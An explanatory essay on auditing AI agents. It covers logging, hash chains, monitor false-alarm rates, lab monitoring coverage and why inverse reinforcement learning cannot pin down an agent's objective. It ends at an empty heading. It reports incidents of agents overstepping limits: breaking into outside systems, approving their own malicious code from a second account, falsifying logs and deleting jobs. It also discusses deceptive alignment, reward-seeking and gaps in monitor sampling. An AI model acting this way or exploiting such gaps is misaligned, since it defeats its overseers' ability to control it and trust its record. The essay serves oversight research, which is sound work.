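# Why an AI agent's actions are easier to audit than its objectives, and what that means for enforcement

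## Actions, objectives and the difference in what can be seen

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model treats the task as finished. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, search the web and spend money. An action is anything the agent does that has an effect outside the model, such as a command, a message or a payment. An objective is what the agent is trying to bring about.

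People responsible for an AI agent need to know about both its actions and its objectives. Audit trails and payment records settled questions about conduct long before AI existed, and they work for agents too. Nothing comparable exists for objectives. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that no established method reliably attributes goals to such systems. A company that may want to restrict its agent's aims as well as its spending has to ask how it would detect a breach of either rule.

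### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to read a file. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

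The model only produces text. To affect the world, that text has to pass through software that somebody else wrote and that can keep a copy.

Suppose a company has an agent that buys its laboratory supplies. Its instructions are to find what staff ask for, compare suppliers, pay, and write a short note justifying each purchase. It has a supplier search, an email account and access to the payment system. A manager scores the notes every week. When a request for a centrifuge comes in, the model calls the supplier search, and the harness runs it and returns four quotes. The model then writes some reasoning and requests a payment of £4,300. The payment system returns a receipt, and the model writes its note and stops.

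How much of this run is recorded depends on settings. OpenTelemetry maintains a widely used open standard for telemetry, the data that software emits about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend recording the name of each tool the agent uses, but make the arguments and results optional. They also leave out instructions and model messages by default, because these are bulky and often sensitive. With those defaults, a log of the centrifuge purchase would show a call to the payment tool but not the amount or the payee. For the agents OpenAI hosts, recording is on by default and covers tool calls with their arguments and, where available, their results, according to OpenAI's *Tracing*. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that the operator has to turn on telemetry export, and then separately enable the inclusion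 of prompt text, response text and tool call details. Software therefore does not always record the actions it could, but changing the configuration can fix this.

Current models write out a chain of thought, the text in which they work through a problem before they act or answer, but the large developers do not give customers all of it. Anthropic never returns the raw text. It returns a summary and an encrypted copy, which the customer's software passes back unchanged at the next step. For one model, Claude Mythos Preview, customers have to request even the summary, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* also says that users see reasoning only in summarised form, and gives safety as the reason. In the history of a Codex run that Bolin prints, a tool call appears in plain text with the exact command,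 while a reasoning entry contains a short summary and a block of encrypted characters that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The company that owns the purchasing agent can therefore see each payment exactly, but only a summary of the reasoning behind it.

Long runs lose more of the record, because a model can take in only so much text at once and harnesses compact the history as it grows. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* describes the usual practice of summarising what has happened so far, keeping the summary and dropping the raw transcript. Codex now does this automatically and carries part of the result forward as another encrypted item. An operator who wants the whole transcript therefore has to store it separately. None of these logging schemes includes the model's internal computations, the numbers from which it produces each word.

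### Two rules and the evidence for a breach

The company gives its purchasing agent two rules. The payment rule restricts the agent's actions by forbidding any payment above £5,000 without a manager's approval. The loyalty rule restricts its objectives, requiring it to seek the company's interest rather than a good review score. This second rule is meant to guard against reward-seeking, in which an agent pursues whatever it believes its grader will score highly, even against the wishes of the people it works for.

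A breach of the payment rule is easy to describe. There is a payment of £6,200 and no approval with an earlier timestamp. Both facts are in systems the agent does not run (assuming the company has set up its permissions sensibly), and an accountant who knows nothing about AI can check them.

A breach of the loyalty rule is much harder to describe. An agent devoted to the company and one devoted to its score would both buy the centrifuge from a reputable supplier and write a clear, well-argued note. Now suppose the agent ordered the wrong rotor last week, an email from the supplier makes the mistake plain, and the agent leaves the mistake out of its note. This looks more like score-seeking, but the log shows only the omission. The agent may have missed the email's significance, or judged that returning the part would cost more than keeping it. Arghal and colleagues note that consistent failure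 may reflect limited ability rather than a different goal, and that a system with the wrong goal may behave well when good behaviour is useful to it.

If the agent's chain of thought mentioned protecting the rating, that would be far stronger evidence. But the company would need access to the chain of thought and some reason to trust it as an account of why the agent acted. Even then, the company would have learned about only one week's note, and the loyalty rule applies to everything the agent does.

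### Three meanings of "objective"

Part of the trouble is that people use one word for three things.

The assigned objective is the goal written in the agent's instructions, here "buy what staff ask for at good value". Because it is text, a harness can log it as easily as it logs a payment, and an auditor can read it. Rules about which tasks people may give an agent are therefore no harder to check than the payment rule. Objectives are harder to audit than actions only when "objective" means something other than the assigned objective.

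A second meaning of "objective" is the pattern that best predicts a system's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure how much it helps. The method takes a candidate goal and models how a system pursuing it would behave at every level of competence, otherwise assuming as little as possible. It then measures how much better the best of these models predicts the system's actual behaviour than random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best cheese-seeking model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or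 about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

An auditor could in principle run the same calculation on the purchasing agent's log, once with "maximises its review score" as the hypothesis and once with "maximises the company's interest". If the score tracked the company's interest in every logged purchase, the two figures would be equal. The result also depends on how the candidate objectives are worded. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the answer depends on how the observer has modelled goals and agents. That conclusion may be too strong for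 practical purposes, since some descriptions predict behaviour better than others, but "the company's interest" is just as ambiguous as the mouse's goal and could mean this quarter's budget or the next ten years' research.

"Objective" can also mean a goal that the model represents internally and that drives its choices. *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a 2026 paper, describes goals as mental representations that control rational behaviour and combine flexibly with knowledge of the world. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) drew a distinction that much later work relies on, between behavioural objectives and mesa-objectives. A behavioural objective is the one a system's behaviour appears to serve. A mesa-objective is one that a trained model uses internally to search through options and pick those that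 score well. A bottle cap has a behavioural objective in the trivial sense that it reliably acts like a bottle cap, but it has no mesa-objective because it doesn't search for anything. Whether a system has a mesa-objective depends on its internal structure, and Hubinger and colleagues say explicitly that a trained model need not have one. It may run on a set of habits instead. In that case, a loyalty rule that presupposes a goal inside the purchasing agent has nothing to apply to, although the agent's habits could still cost the company money.

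An experiment by Arghal and colleagues shows how these meanings of "objective" can differ. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, steer through small grid mazes to a goal square. In one version, they left a key in the maze but removed the door it opened, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. The assigned objective was to reach the goal square. The pattern that predicts the behaviour is roughly "reach the goal square, with some pull towards keys". The moves alone don't show whether the model contains anything like a goal of having keys, or has only learned from its training text that keys in mazes tend to matter.

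An agent's latent objective is what it actually pursues across situations, including ones nobody has observed yet. The predictive pattern and the internal goal are two accounts of what this objective is, and the asymmetry concerns both.

### What the asymmetry claims

"Actions are easier to audit than objectives" bundles together three claims, and each could turn out true or false without the others.

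One difference is that an agent's actions cross the boundary between the model and other software, while its latent objective stays inside the model. *Governing AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, notes that developers can design agents to record their own activities automatically, which arguably makes their actions more legible than those of human agents. The same passage describes current agents as black boxes. The distinction would be weaker if researchers could read goals from a model's internal computations, or if agents could act by routes that no software records. Written reasoning is an intermediate case because it does cross the boundary, at least in summary. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from internal computation to written reasoning, to action, and then to an outside monitor, in which each link has its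 own limits.

A reviewer can often check a rule about an action against a single event, while a rule about an objective concerns what the agent would do in other situations. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Throughout training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" call for the same moves. They lead to different moves only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The purchasing agent's log has the same gap if it covers only weeks in which a manager was scoring the notes. Many action rules also require checking more than one event. Two payments of £3,100 for a single instrument comply with the payment rule as written but defeat its purpose. Redrafting the rule to count per purchase rather than per payment can fix that. It is less clear how redrafting could help with the loyalty rule, and formal results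 show how little behaviour can reveal about objectives even when the observer has unlimited data.

The claim about concealment is that an agent can gain by hiding its objective but still has to act to achieve it. An agent pursuing a high score does better if its manager believes it isn't, but it cannot buy a centrifuge without a payment going through. Hubinger and colleagues call an extreme version deceptive alignment, in which a model understands what its training rewards and complies in order to pursue some other goal. This claim assumes more about the agent than the claims about interface and scope, which would hold even for a perfectly candid agent. The agent must be able to model its overseers and have a reason to mislead them. The contrast between objectives and actions is also weaker if agents can tamper with the logs, because they can then hide their actions too.

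### Logging, monitoring, auditing, verifying, enforcing

Writers on AI oversight use these words loosely, but the differences between them matter for the two rules. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says that common terminology for monitoring deployed AI is still at an early stage.

Logging means keeping a record of events, whether or not anyone reads it. Monitoring means examining what the agent does while it runs, early enough to step in. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper, treats activity logs and real-time monitoring as separate measures and distinguishes both from explainability, which means understanding why a system produced a particular output. Logging and monitoring are enough to check the payment rule, but checking the loyalty rule requires something closer to an explanation.

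An audit is a systematic examination of a model, a set of records or an organisation against a stated standard, at a time the auditor chooses. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a 2025 paper, includes logging and monitoring among the things internal auditors could give assurance about. In *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues use "auditing" more narrowly, to mean examining models for worrying behaviour before release, with monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. An alignment audit investigates whether a model has objectives that its developers did not want.

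Verifying a fact means establishing it well enough for a third party, such as a court or an insurer, to act on it. Many audits do not meet that standard. An auditor who reads six months of the purchasing agent's notes may have good reason to suspect that the agent is trying to impress the manager, and the company could reasonably respond by changing how it scores the notes. The same suspicion would probably not be enough to hold the agent's developer in breach of contract.

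Enforcing a rule means preventing breaches, or detecting them and attaching consequences. It often goes along with monitoring. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) defines meaningful human oversight as the ability to watch agents in real time and override them where necessary, and warns that this is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale. But enforcement does not always need an observer. If the payment system rejects any transfer above £5,000 that lacks an approval code, the limit holds even when nobody looks at a log or audits the agent. No payment system can reject a purchase on the grounds that the agent made it for the sake of its score, so enforcing the loyalty rule would require another method.

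## How an agent's actions are recorded and reviewed, and where that falls short

An operator can record an agent's actions at the harness, the gateway to its tools, the operating system, the network and the service the agent acts on. No single point captures everything, and even a complete record is of little use if nobody reads it.

### Where the records come from

Suppose the purchasing agent writes and runs a short program that places twelve orders. The harness records the command and whatever the program prints. An investigation usually starts with the harness because it is the only one of the five points that holds the user's request, the model's messages and the actions in one sequence. But the harness cannot record what else the program does while it runs.

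Many companies put a gateway between their agents and their tools. The gateway is software that holds the passwords, checks whether an agent may make a given call, and passes the call on. It gives the company one record in one format, even when its teams use different harnesses. But if the ordering program contacts a supplier's website directly, the gateway doesn't record it.

The operating system can log every program that starts, the account it runs under and the files it opens. It is hard for an agent to keep its actions out of these records, but they are tedious to read because one instruction may produce thousands of events with no indication of their purpose. Network logs list each connection's destination, time and size, but usually not its contents, because they are encrypted.

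System and network logs matter most when an agent does something nobody planned for. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had reached the real internet during security tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. The prompts had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic concedes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it now blocks outbound traffic by default on its own computing clusters and records more of what happens on each machine there.

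The last point is the service itself, such as the bank or the supplier. Its records are the hardest for an agent to alter, and its staff may notice things the operator does not. In one of the July cases, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, before Anthropic knew it was there.

A bank may have a perfect record of a payment and still not know that an agent made it. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposed a remedy in 2024, when agents were much less capable: an identifier attached to an agent's requests, much as a web browser attaches a header to its own. The identifier could lead to an "agent card" listing the underlying system, the agent's permissions, the goals its user had given it and the people responsible for it. A service could refuse requests that lacked one. A regulator who received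 a fraud complaint could trace the agent and ask its operator to shut it down. (The goals on such a card would be assigned objectives, not latent ones.)

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent submitted a change containing hidden malicious code to an open-source project, then approved it from a second account it controlled, according to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). To the project, this looked like the work of two contributors. Identifiers would have linked the two accounts if the operator had attached them and the agent could not remove them. The 2024 paper acknowledges that people who download a model and run it themselves can bypass the companies that would normally attach identifiers.

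### What a log entry should contain

An entry is useful if someone who was not there can reconstruct the action from it. An entry for the centrifuge purchase might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Run and step | Run 5512, step 9 |
| Agent | Purchasing agent, with model and harness versions |
| Parent agent | None |
| Authority | Request from a named laboratory technician |
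| Action | Pay £4,300 to a named supplier, with the quote number |
| Permission check | Below £5,000, no approval needed |
| Result | Paid, with the bank's receipt number |
| Instructions in force | Version 14 |
| Fingerprint | A number computed from this entry and the one before it |

Agents can start other agents, so an auditor needs the parent field to trace a sub-agent's payment back to the request that led to it. The result field shows whether a payment was completed or only attempted. Version numbers let an investigator rerun the step under the same conditions. Taylor, summarising *Loss of Oversight* for the forum LessWrong, advises developers to keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour, and calls logging and incident response neglected research areas.

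### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands on the machine that stores its log can change the log. It can do this by accident, for example by running a command to free up disk space. It can also do it deliberately, as agents did when they falsified records in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The usual precaution is to send each entry immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but won't change or delete old ones, and to keep that system's passwords away from the agent.

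People, including the administrators of the separate system, can also tamper with logs. A hash chain makes later edits detectable by giving each entry a short fingerprint, which a hash function computes from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint.

A simplified version uses ordinary arithmetic. Starting from 0, the system multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the amount paid, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint. In this example, the agent makes three payments, the second of which breaks the £5,000 limit, and somebody later changes that entry to £4,900.

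| Entry | Original payment | Original fingerprint | Payment after the edit | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4,300 | 312 | £4,300 | 312 |
| 2 | £6,200 | 408 | £4,900 | 105 |
| 3 | £150 | 15 | £150 | 885 |

An auditor who recomputes the second fingerprint gets 105, while the log still contains 408. If the forger changes 408 to 105, the third entry's fingerprint no longer matches. The forger can recompute that one too, but then the chain ends in 885 instead of 15. The company can detect this if it has stored a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere, for example with its external auditor. Without that copy, someone who controls the whole log could rebuild the chain undetected.

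The toy rule is weak because a payment of £5,203 would also produce 408. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. A hash chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the last deposited fingerprint. It cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every action. To check either, an auditor has to compare records made in different places. If the bank's statement shows a payment that is missing from the harness log, either the log is incomplete or the agent used a route that the harness did not cover.

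A fault at Anthropic shows why logging should also be independent of the controls it checks. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting switched off the filters that block dangerous biological content for contractors chatting with its models. The same setting also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains. Anthropic could check the period afterwards only because it still had the raw transcripts. An agent's log could fail in the same way, although these were human conversations rather than agent runs.

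### From a million actions to fifty transcripts

Review usually begins with fixed rules. Software can check every payment against the £5,000 limit with very little computation, and it can hold any command that is not on an approved list until a person allows it. These rules work for breaches that someone anticipated. For everything else, developers use an AI monitor, a separate model that reads the agent's transcript and flags anything suspicious. People then review some of what it flags.

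Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when bad actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are bad. The company's monitor catches 95% of bad actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 5,009.5 ≈ 0.19%, or about 1 in 530

Checking every alarm for five minutes would take about 417 hours, a full day's work for 52 people. A monitor that caught every bad action would barely change this. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 100,000.

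Anthropic's risk report of April 2026 describes how it monitors the agents its own staff use. One monitor flagged 1.2% of ordinary traffic. Another flagged 0.3%, which rose to 1% after Anthropic switched to a version that reasons in writing before it decides. A second stage discards 95% of that monitor's flags, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week in full. When staff planted five transcripts of simulated attacks in a day's traffic, the second stage forwarded four of them.

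In the example, a filter like that would cut 5,000 alarms a day to about 250, of which seven or eight would be real. Reviewers would spend far less time on false alarms, but they would miss two of the bad actions that the monitor had caught. Five transcripts are also too few for a reliable estimate. In practice, the first stage flagged two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and the second stage filtered out both. Anthropic thinks this happened because it had designed the second stage to look for more dangerous behaviour.

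The company first has to decide how much traffic the monitors will read. The April report and the blog's summary of the August report give nearly the same figures.

| Anthropic's internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with written reasoning, from the most common agent harnesses | Response only | All |
| Other responses with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
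| Consequential tool calls, from the most common agent harnesses | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and response | 0.02% |

A 25% sample covers more than a quarter of the activity, because the prompt at each step contains the run so far. If a run includes ten consequential tool calls, each with an independent 25% chance of selection, the monitor has about a 94% chance of reading at least one of them (1 − 0.75¹⁰). At a 0.2% sampling rate, the chance is 2%. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents at the UK AI Security Institute that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

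OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and the review arrives about 30 minutes later, according to *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, in the trade publication Help Net Security. OpenAI and one other company are the only two known to have published anything about this kind of after-the-fact monitoring, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI concludes that outsiders still cannot judge how well either company's system works. For example, OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of simulated attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection.

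That delay can mean a review explains harm instead of preventing it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied hazard-analysis methods from industries such as aviation to a typical AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. One gap they identified was between a 30-minute monitoring delay and the speed at which agents act. By the time a warning arrives, a colleague may already have merged the agent's code. For its riskiest tests, Anthropic now uses a classifier that can block a tool call before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

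### Records that nobody read, and one that nobody made

Logs can reveal an agent's break-ins quickly, but they can easily go unreviewed. Anthropic began going through 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three break-ins, which involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Evidence of the earliest ones had been in the transcripts since April. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

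Anthropic began looking for the incidents only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic's description of its earlier practice partly supports this. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

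In another case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this without a record of its actions, which would have been the best evidence of what it was trying to do.

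Even if every log were complete, people would have limited time to review them. At Anthropic, people had to judge each training environment that automated checks had flagged as faulty, and by spring 2026 the faults were accumulating faster than staff could fix them.

### Actions that look harmless one at a time

Many harmful actions are harder to recognise than a breach of the payment rule. For example, an agent may routinely delete its own computing jobs, but deleting somebody else's is damaging. The two log entries may be identical except for the owner's name, so recognising the harmful deletion requires knowing which name to expect.

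Sometimes the harm is visible only across a sequence of actions. Anthropic has found attackers using stolen accounts against their owners, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. It therefore plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had arranged for it to keep none. Software teams face a related problem when agents write much of their code. Reviewers approve changes one by one, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that the published procedures make nobody responsible for checking the changes' combined effect.

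Harm can also take months to appear. *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that screens and interviews job applicants, hires some and then assesses how they perform. A bias in its choices might show up only across hundreds of decisions, or across many companies that use similar agents. To find it, somebody would have to keep the logs long after the agent stopped running and combine them with the logs of any agent that took over its work. That is expensive and exposes a lot about the applicants, so the paper recommends collecting more data only where the risk is greater.

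Several agents can together cause harm that isn't visible in any single log. If the pricing agents of five suppliers settle on the same high price, each supplier's log will show a series of plausible price changes. A regulator would need all five logs, matched by time, and even then the parallel prices might reflect a common rise in costs. Messages between the agents would be better evidence. Agents now mostly communicate and store their memories in readable text, but Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems may use formats that people cannot read. A reviewer could then have a log of every message and still learn very little from it.

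Reviewers are not always qualified to judge an agent's work. A manager can tell whether the purchasing agent bought a centrifuge, but may not know whether the rotor suits the experiment. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) notes that agents can appear to succeed when they have lost track of important information or cut corners. Reviewers also tend to rely on the explanation the agent submits with its work. According to Help Net Security, this makes the review less independent even when the reviewer is good. Experts can make mistakes too. Anthropic found that its own staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

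### How far monitoring actions can go

*Loss of Oversight*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, is the broadest assessment of these methods so far. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, and reviewed the research literature. They identified more than twenty ways current oversight could get worse, and concluded that it probably will unless developers act to preserve it.

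They judge that action-only monitoring, which means watching what a model does without reading its reasoning, provides a minimum level of protection but is not sufficient on its own. It works for tasks in which a harmful action is obviously incriminating, such as making a £6,200 payment without approval, but not for those in which the harm is harder to see, such as choosing a subtly unsuitable rotor. Anthropic's detection figures do not show how much action-only monitoring would catch, because its monitors also read the agent's chain of thought and would presumably catch less without it.

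The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions could be enough to prevent harm if developers combined it with stronger controls, such as blocking a suspicious action, undoing it or making the model try again. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains that developers can rely on such controls while the agent is in use if they are enough, but otherwise need better evidence before release that the model itself is trustworthy. An action log cannot supply that evidence for situations the agent has not yet met.

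## Why behaviour alone does not settle the objective

An auditor could try to infer an agent's objective from a complete log of its actions. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the late 1990s and have proved a good deal about when it can be solved. Usually several objectives fit the same behaviour. The differences between them do not always matter in practice, but they can be what the auditor needs to know.

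### From behaviour to reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a system by scoring what it does. A state is the system's situation at a given moment, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), gives a number for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

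Reinforcement learning is a way to find a good policy for a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a policy, or a record of one in action, to a reward function that explains it. The inferred reward function is a hypothesis about what the agent pursues, which may differ from the score its developer used in training.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes every policy equally good. Under any other solution, the observed action in each state must lead to at least as high a total reward as any alternative. This condition rules out some reward functions but usually leaves infinitely many. Ng and Russell suggested preferring a reward function under which the observed policy beats its rivals by a wide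 margin. That gives an auditor a single answer, but the preference comes from the auditor, not the data.

### A three-state example

We can reduce the purchasing agent's job to three states. In Request, a staff member has asked for an instrument. In Quotes, the agent has collected prices from several suppliers. In Done, it has placed the order and the run is over. Suppose the agent always compares suppliers and then orders the best quote. A reward function R that explains this behaviour gives 10 for ordering the best quote, 5 for ordering at once from the first supplier, and 0 for every other step.

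Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to make other reward functions that explain the same behaviour. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This operation is called potential shaping. In the example, let the potentials be 2 for Request, 20 for Quotes and 0 for Done.

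| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Request to Quotes (compare suppliers) | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 |
| Request to Done (order at once) | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Quotes to Done (order the best quote) | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Quotes to Request (start over) | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 20 = −18.2 |

R and R′ rank the choices in the same order by total reward, even though R looks like the reward of an agent that wants a good purchase and R′ looks like that of an agent that enjoys collecting quotes and dislikes placing orders.

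| Choice | Total under R | Total under R′ |
|---|---|---|
| At Request: compare, then order | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 16 + 0.9 × (−10) = 7 |
| At Request: order at once | 5 | 3 |
| At Quotes: order the best quote | 10 | −10 |
| At Quotes: start over, then compare and order | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | −18.2 + 0.9 × 7 = −11.9 |

Comparing suppliers beats ordering at once by 4 under both functions, and ordering the best quote beats starting over by 1.9. An agent with R′ has no reason to go back and forth collecting the 16, because every return to Request subtracts 18.2 from its reward. The formula adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts the same amount when it leaves, so over a whole run the potentials all cancel except that of the starting state, which the agent cannot change.

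Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any reward bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

R and R′ lead to the same purchases in every state, including states nobody has seen yet, as long as the agent plans as well as the theory assumes. The company therefore does not need to know which one its agent has. Multiplying all the rewards by 3 would not change the purchases either. A rule about objectives can ignore this ambiguity.

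We can add a fourth state, Unscored, in which the agent has its quotes but the manager is on leave and nobody will score the note. No action in the first three states leads there, and the log contains no examples of it. Two reward functions that are identical in the three logged states could differ in this one.

| Choice in Unscored | Loyal agent | Score-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Order the best quote | 10 | 0 |
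| Order the first quote on the list | 5 | 1 |

The score-seeking agent gets 1 for ordering the first quote because that saves it the effort of choosing. Potential shaping cannot turn one column into the other because both choices lead from Unscored to Done, so shaping would change both numbers in a column by the same amount. The loyal agent would still prefer the best quote by 5, and the score-seeking agent would still prefer the first one by 1. This difference matters to the company, but a million logged purchases from ordinary weeks would be equally probable under either objective. The ambiguity is harmful because the two rewards agree only where somebody has observed the agent.

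*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) turns this distinction into a general method. It works out which changes to the reward function would leave each kind of data the same, even with an infinite amount of it, and which would leave the result of each use of the inferred reward the same. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

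One of their results concerns an agent that chooses better actions more often than worse ones, in a known proportion. Its complete policy determines its reward except for two possible changes, potential shaping and what they call redistribution. To illustrate redistribution, suppose half of all orders arrive late. An agent that gets 10 for a punctual delivery and 0 for a late one expects 5 per order, and so does an agent that gets 5 either way. They behave identically while the odds stay the same. If a new courier delivers 90% of orders on time, the first agent expects 9 per order from it and the second still expects 5, so only the first has a reason to pay extra for it. An auditor who had inferred either reward could predict the agent perfectly until the courier changed.

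### When the agent's competence is also unknown

All of these results assume that the auditor knows how well the agent turns its objective into action. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) drops that assumption. It splits an agent into a reward function and a planner, whatever process turns the reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy.

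In the purchasing example, one pair is R with a planner that picks the highest total. Another is −R with a planner that picks the lowest. Under −R, the totals at Request are −9 for comparing suppliers and −5 for ordering at once, so the second planner also compares suppliers. The second agent has exactly the wrong objective, but its behaviour doesn't reveal this because its planner picks the worst option by that objective.

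The three-state example contains a less extreme case than that pair. An agent with R′ that looks only one step ahead compares suppliers (16 against 3) and then orders the best quote (−10 against −18.2), just as a far-sighted agent with R does. A short-sighted agent with R would order at once, because 5 is more than 0. Potential shaping is therefore harmless only if the auditor is right about how the agent plans.

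Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer cannot reliably identify an agent's objective by choosing the simplest explanation that fits its behaviour. Three absurd explanations always fit: a perfect maximiser rewarded for doing whatever the agent does, a perfect minimiser with the negative of that reward, and a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever its reward is. Each is little more than a description of the behaviour, so none can be much more complicated than the simplest explanation that fits. The true explanation of a human's behaviour may well be more complicated than all three, because it has to include our biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observation can supply them.

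An agent with −R and a perverse planner would buy the right centrifuge in every possible situation, even Unscored, so the ambiguity is harmless for predicting purchases. It becomes harmful when somebody changes the planner or the objective but not both. If the developer releases a new version that plans better but keeps the old objective, an agent with −R will behave differently from one with R. The same problem arises if the company builds a second agent to pursue the objective it inferred from the first.

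The note that left out the wrong rotor is a more ordinary version of the problem. The auditor can measure the agent's competence separately, for example by giving it emails like the one it may have overlooked, when nothing depends on its answer, and counting how often it spots the mistake. If it spots 99 out of 100, it is unlikely to have missed the original by accident. This works only if the agent does its best on the test.

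### The verifiability theorem

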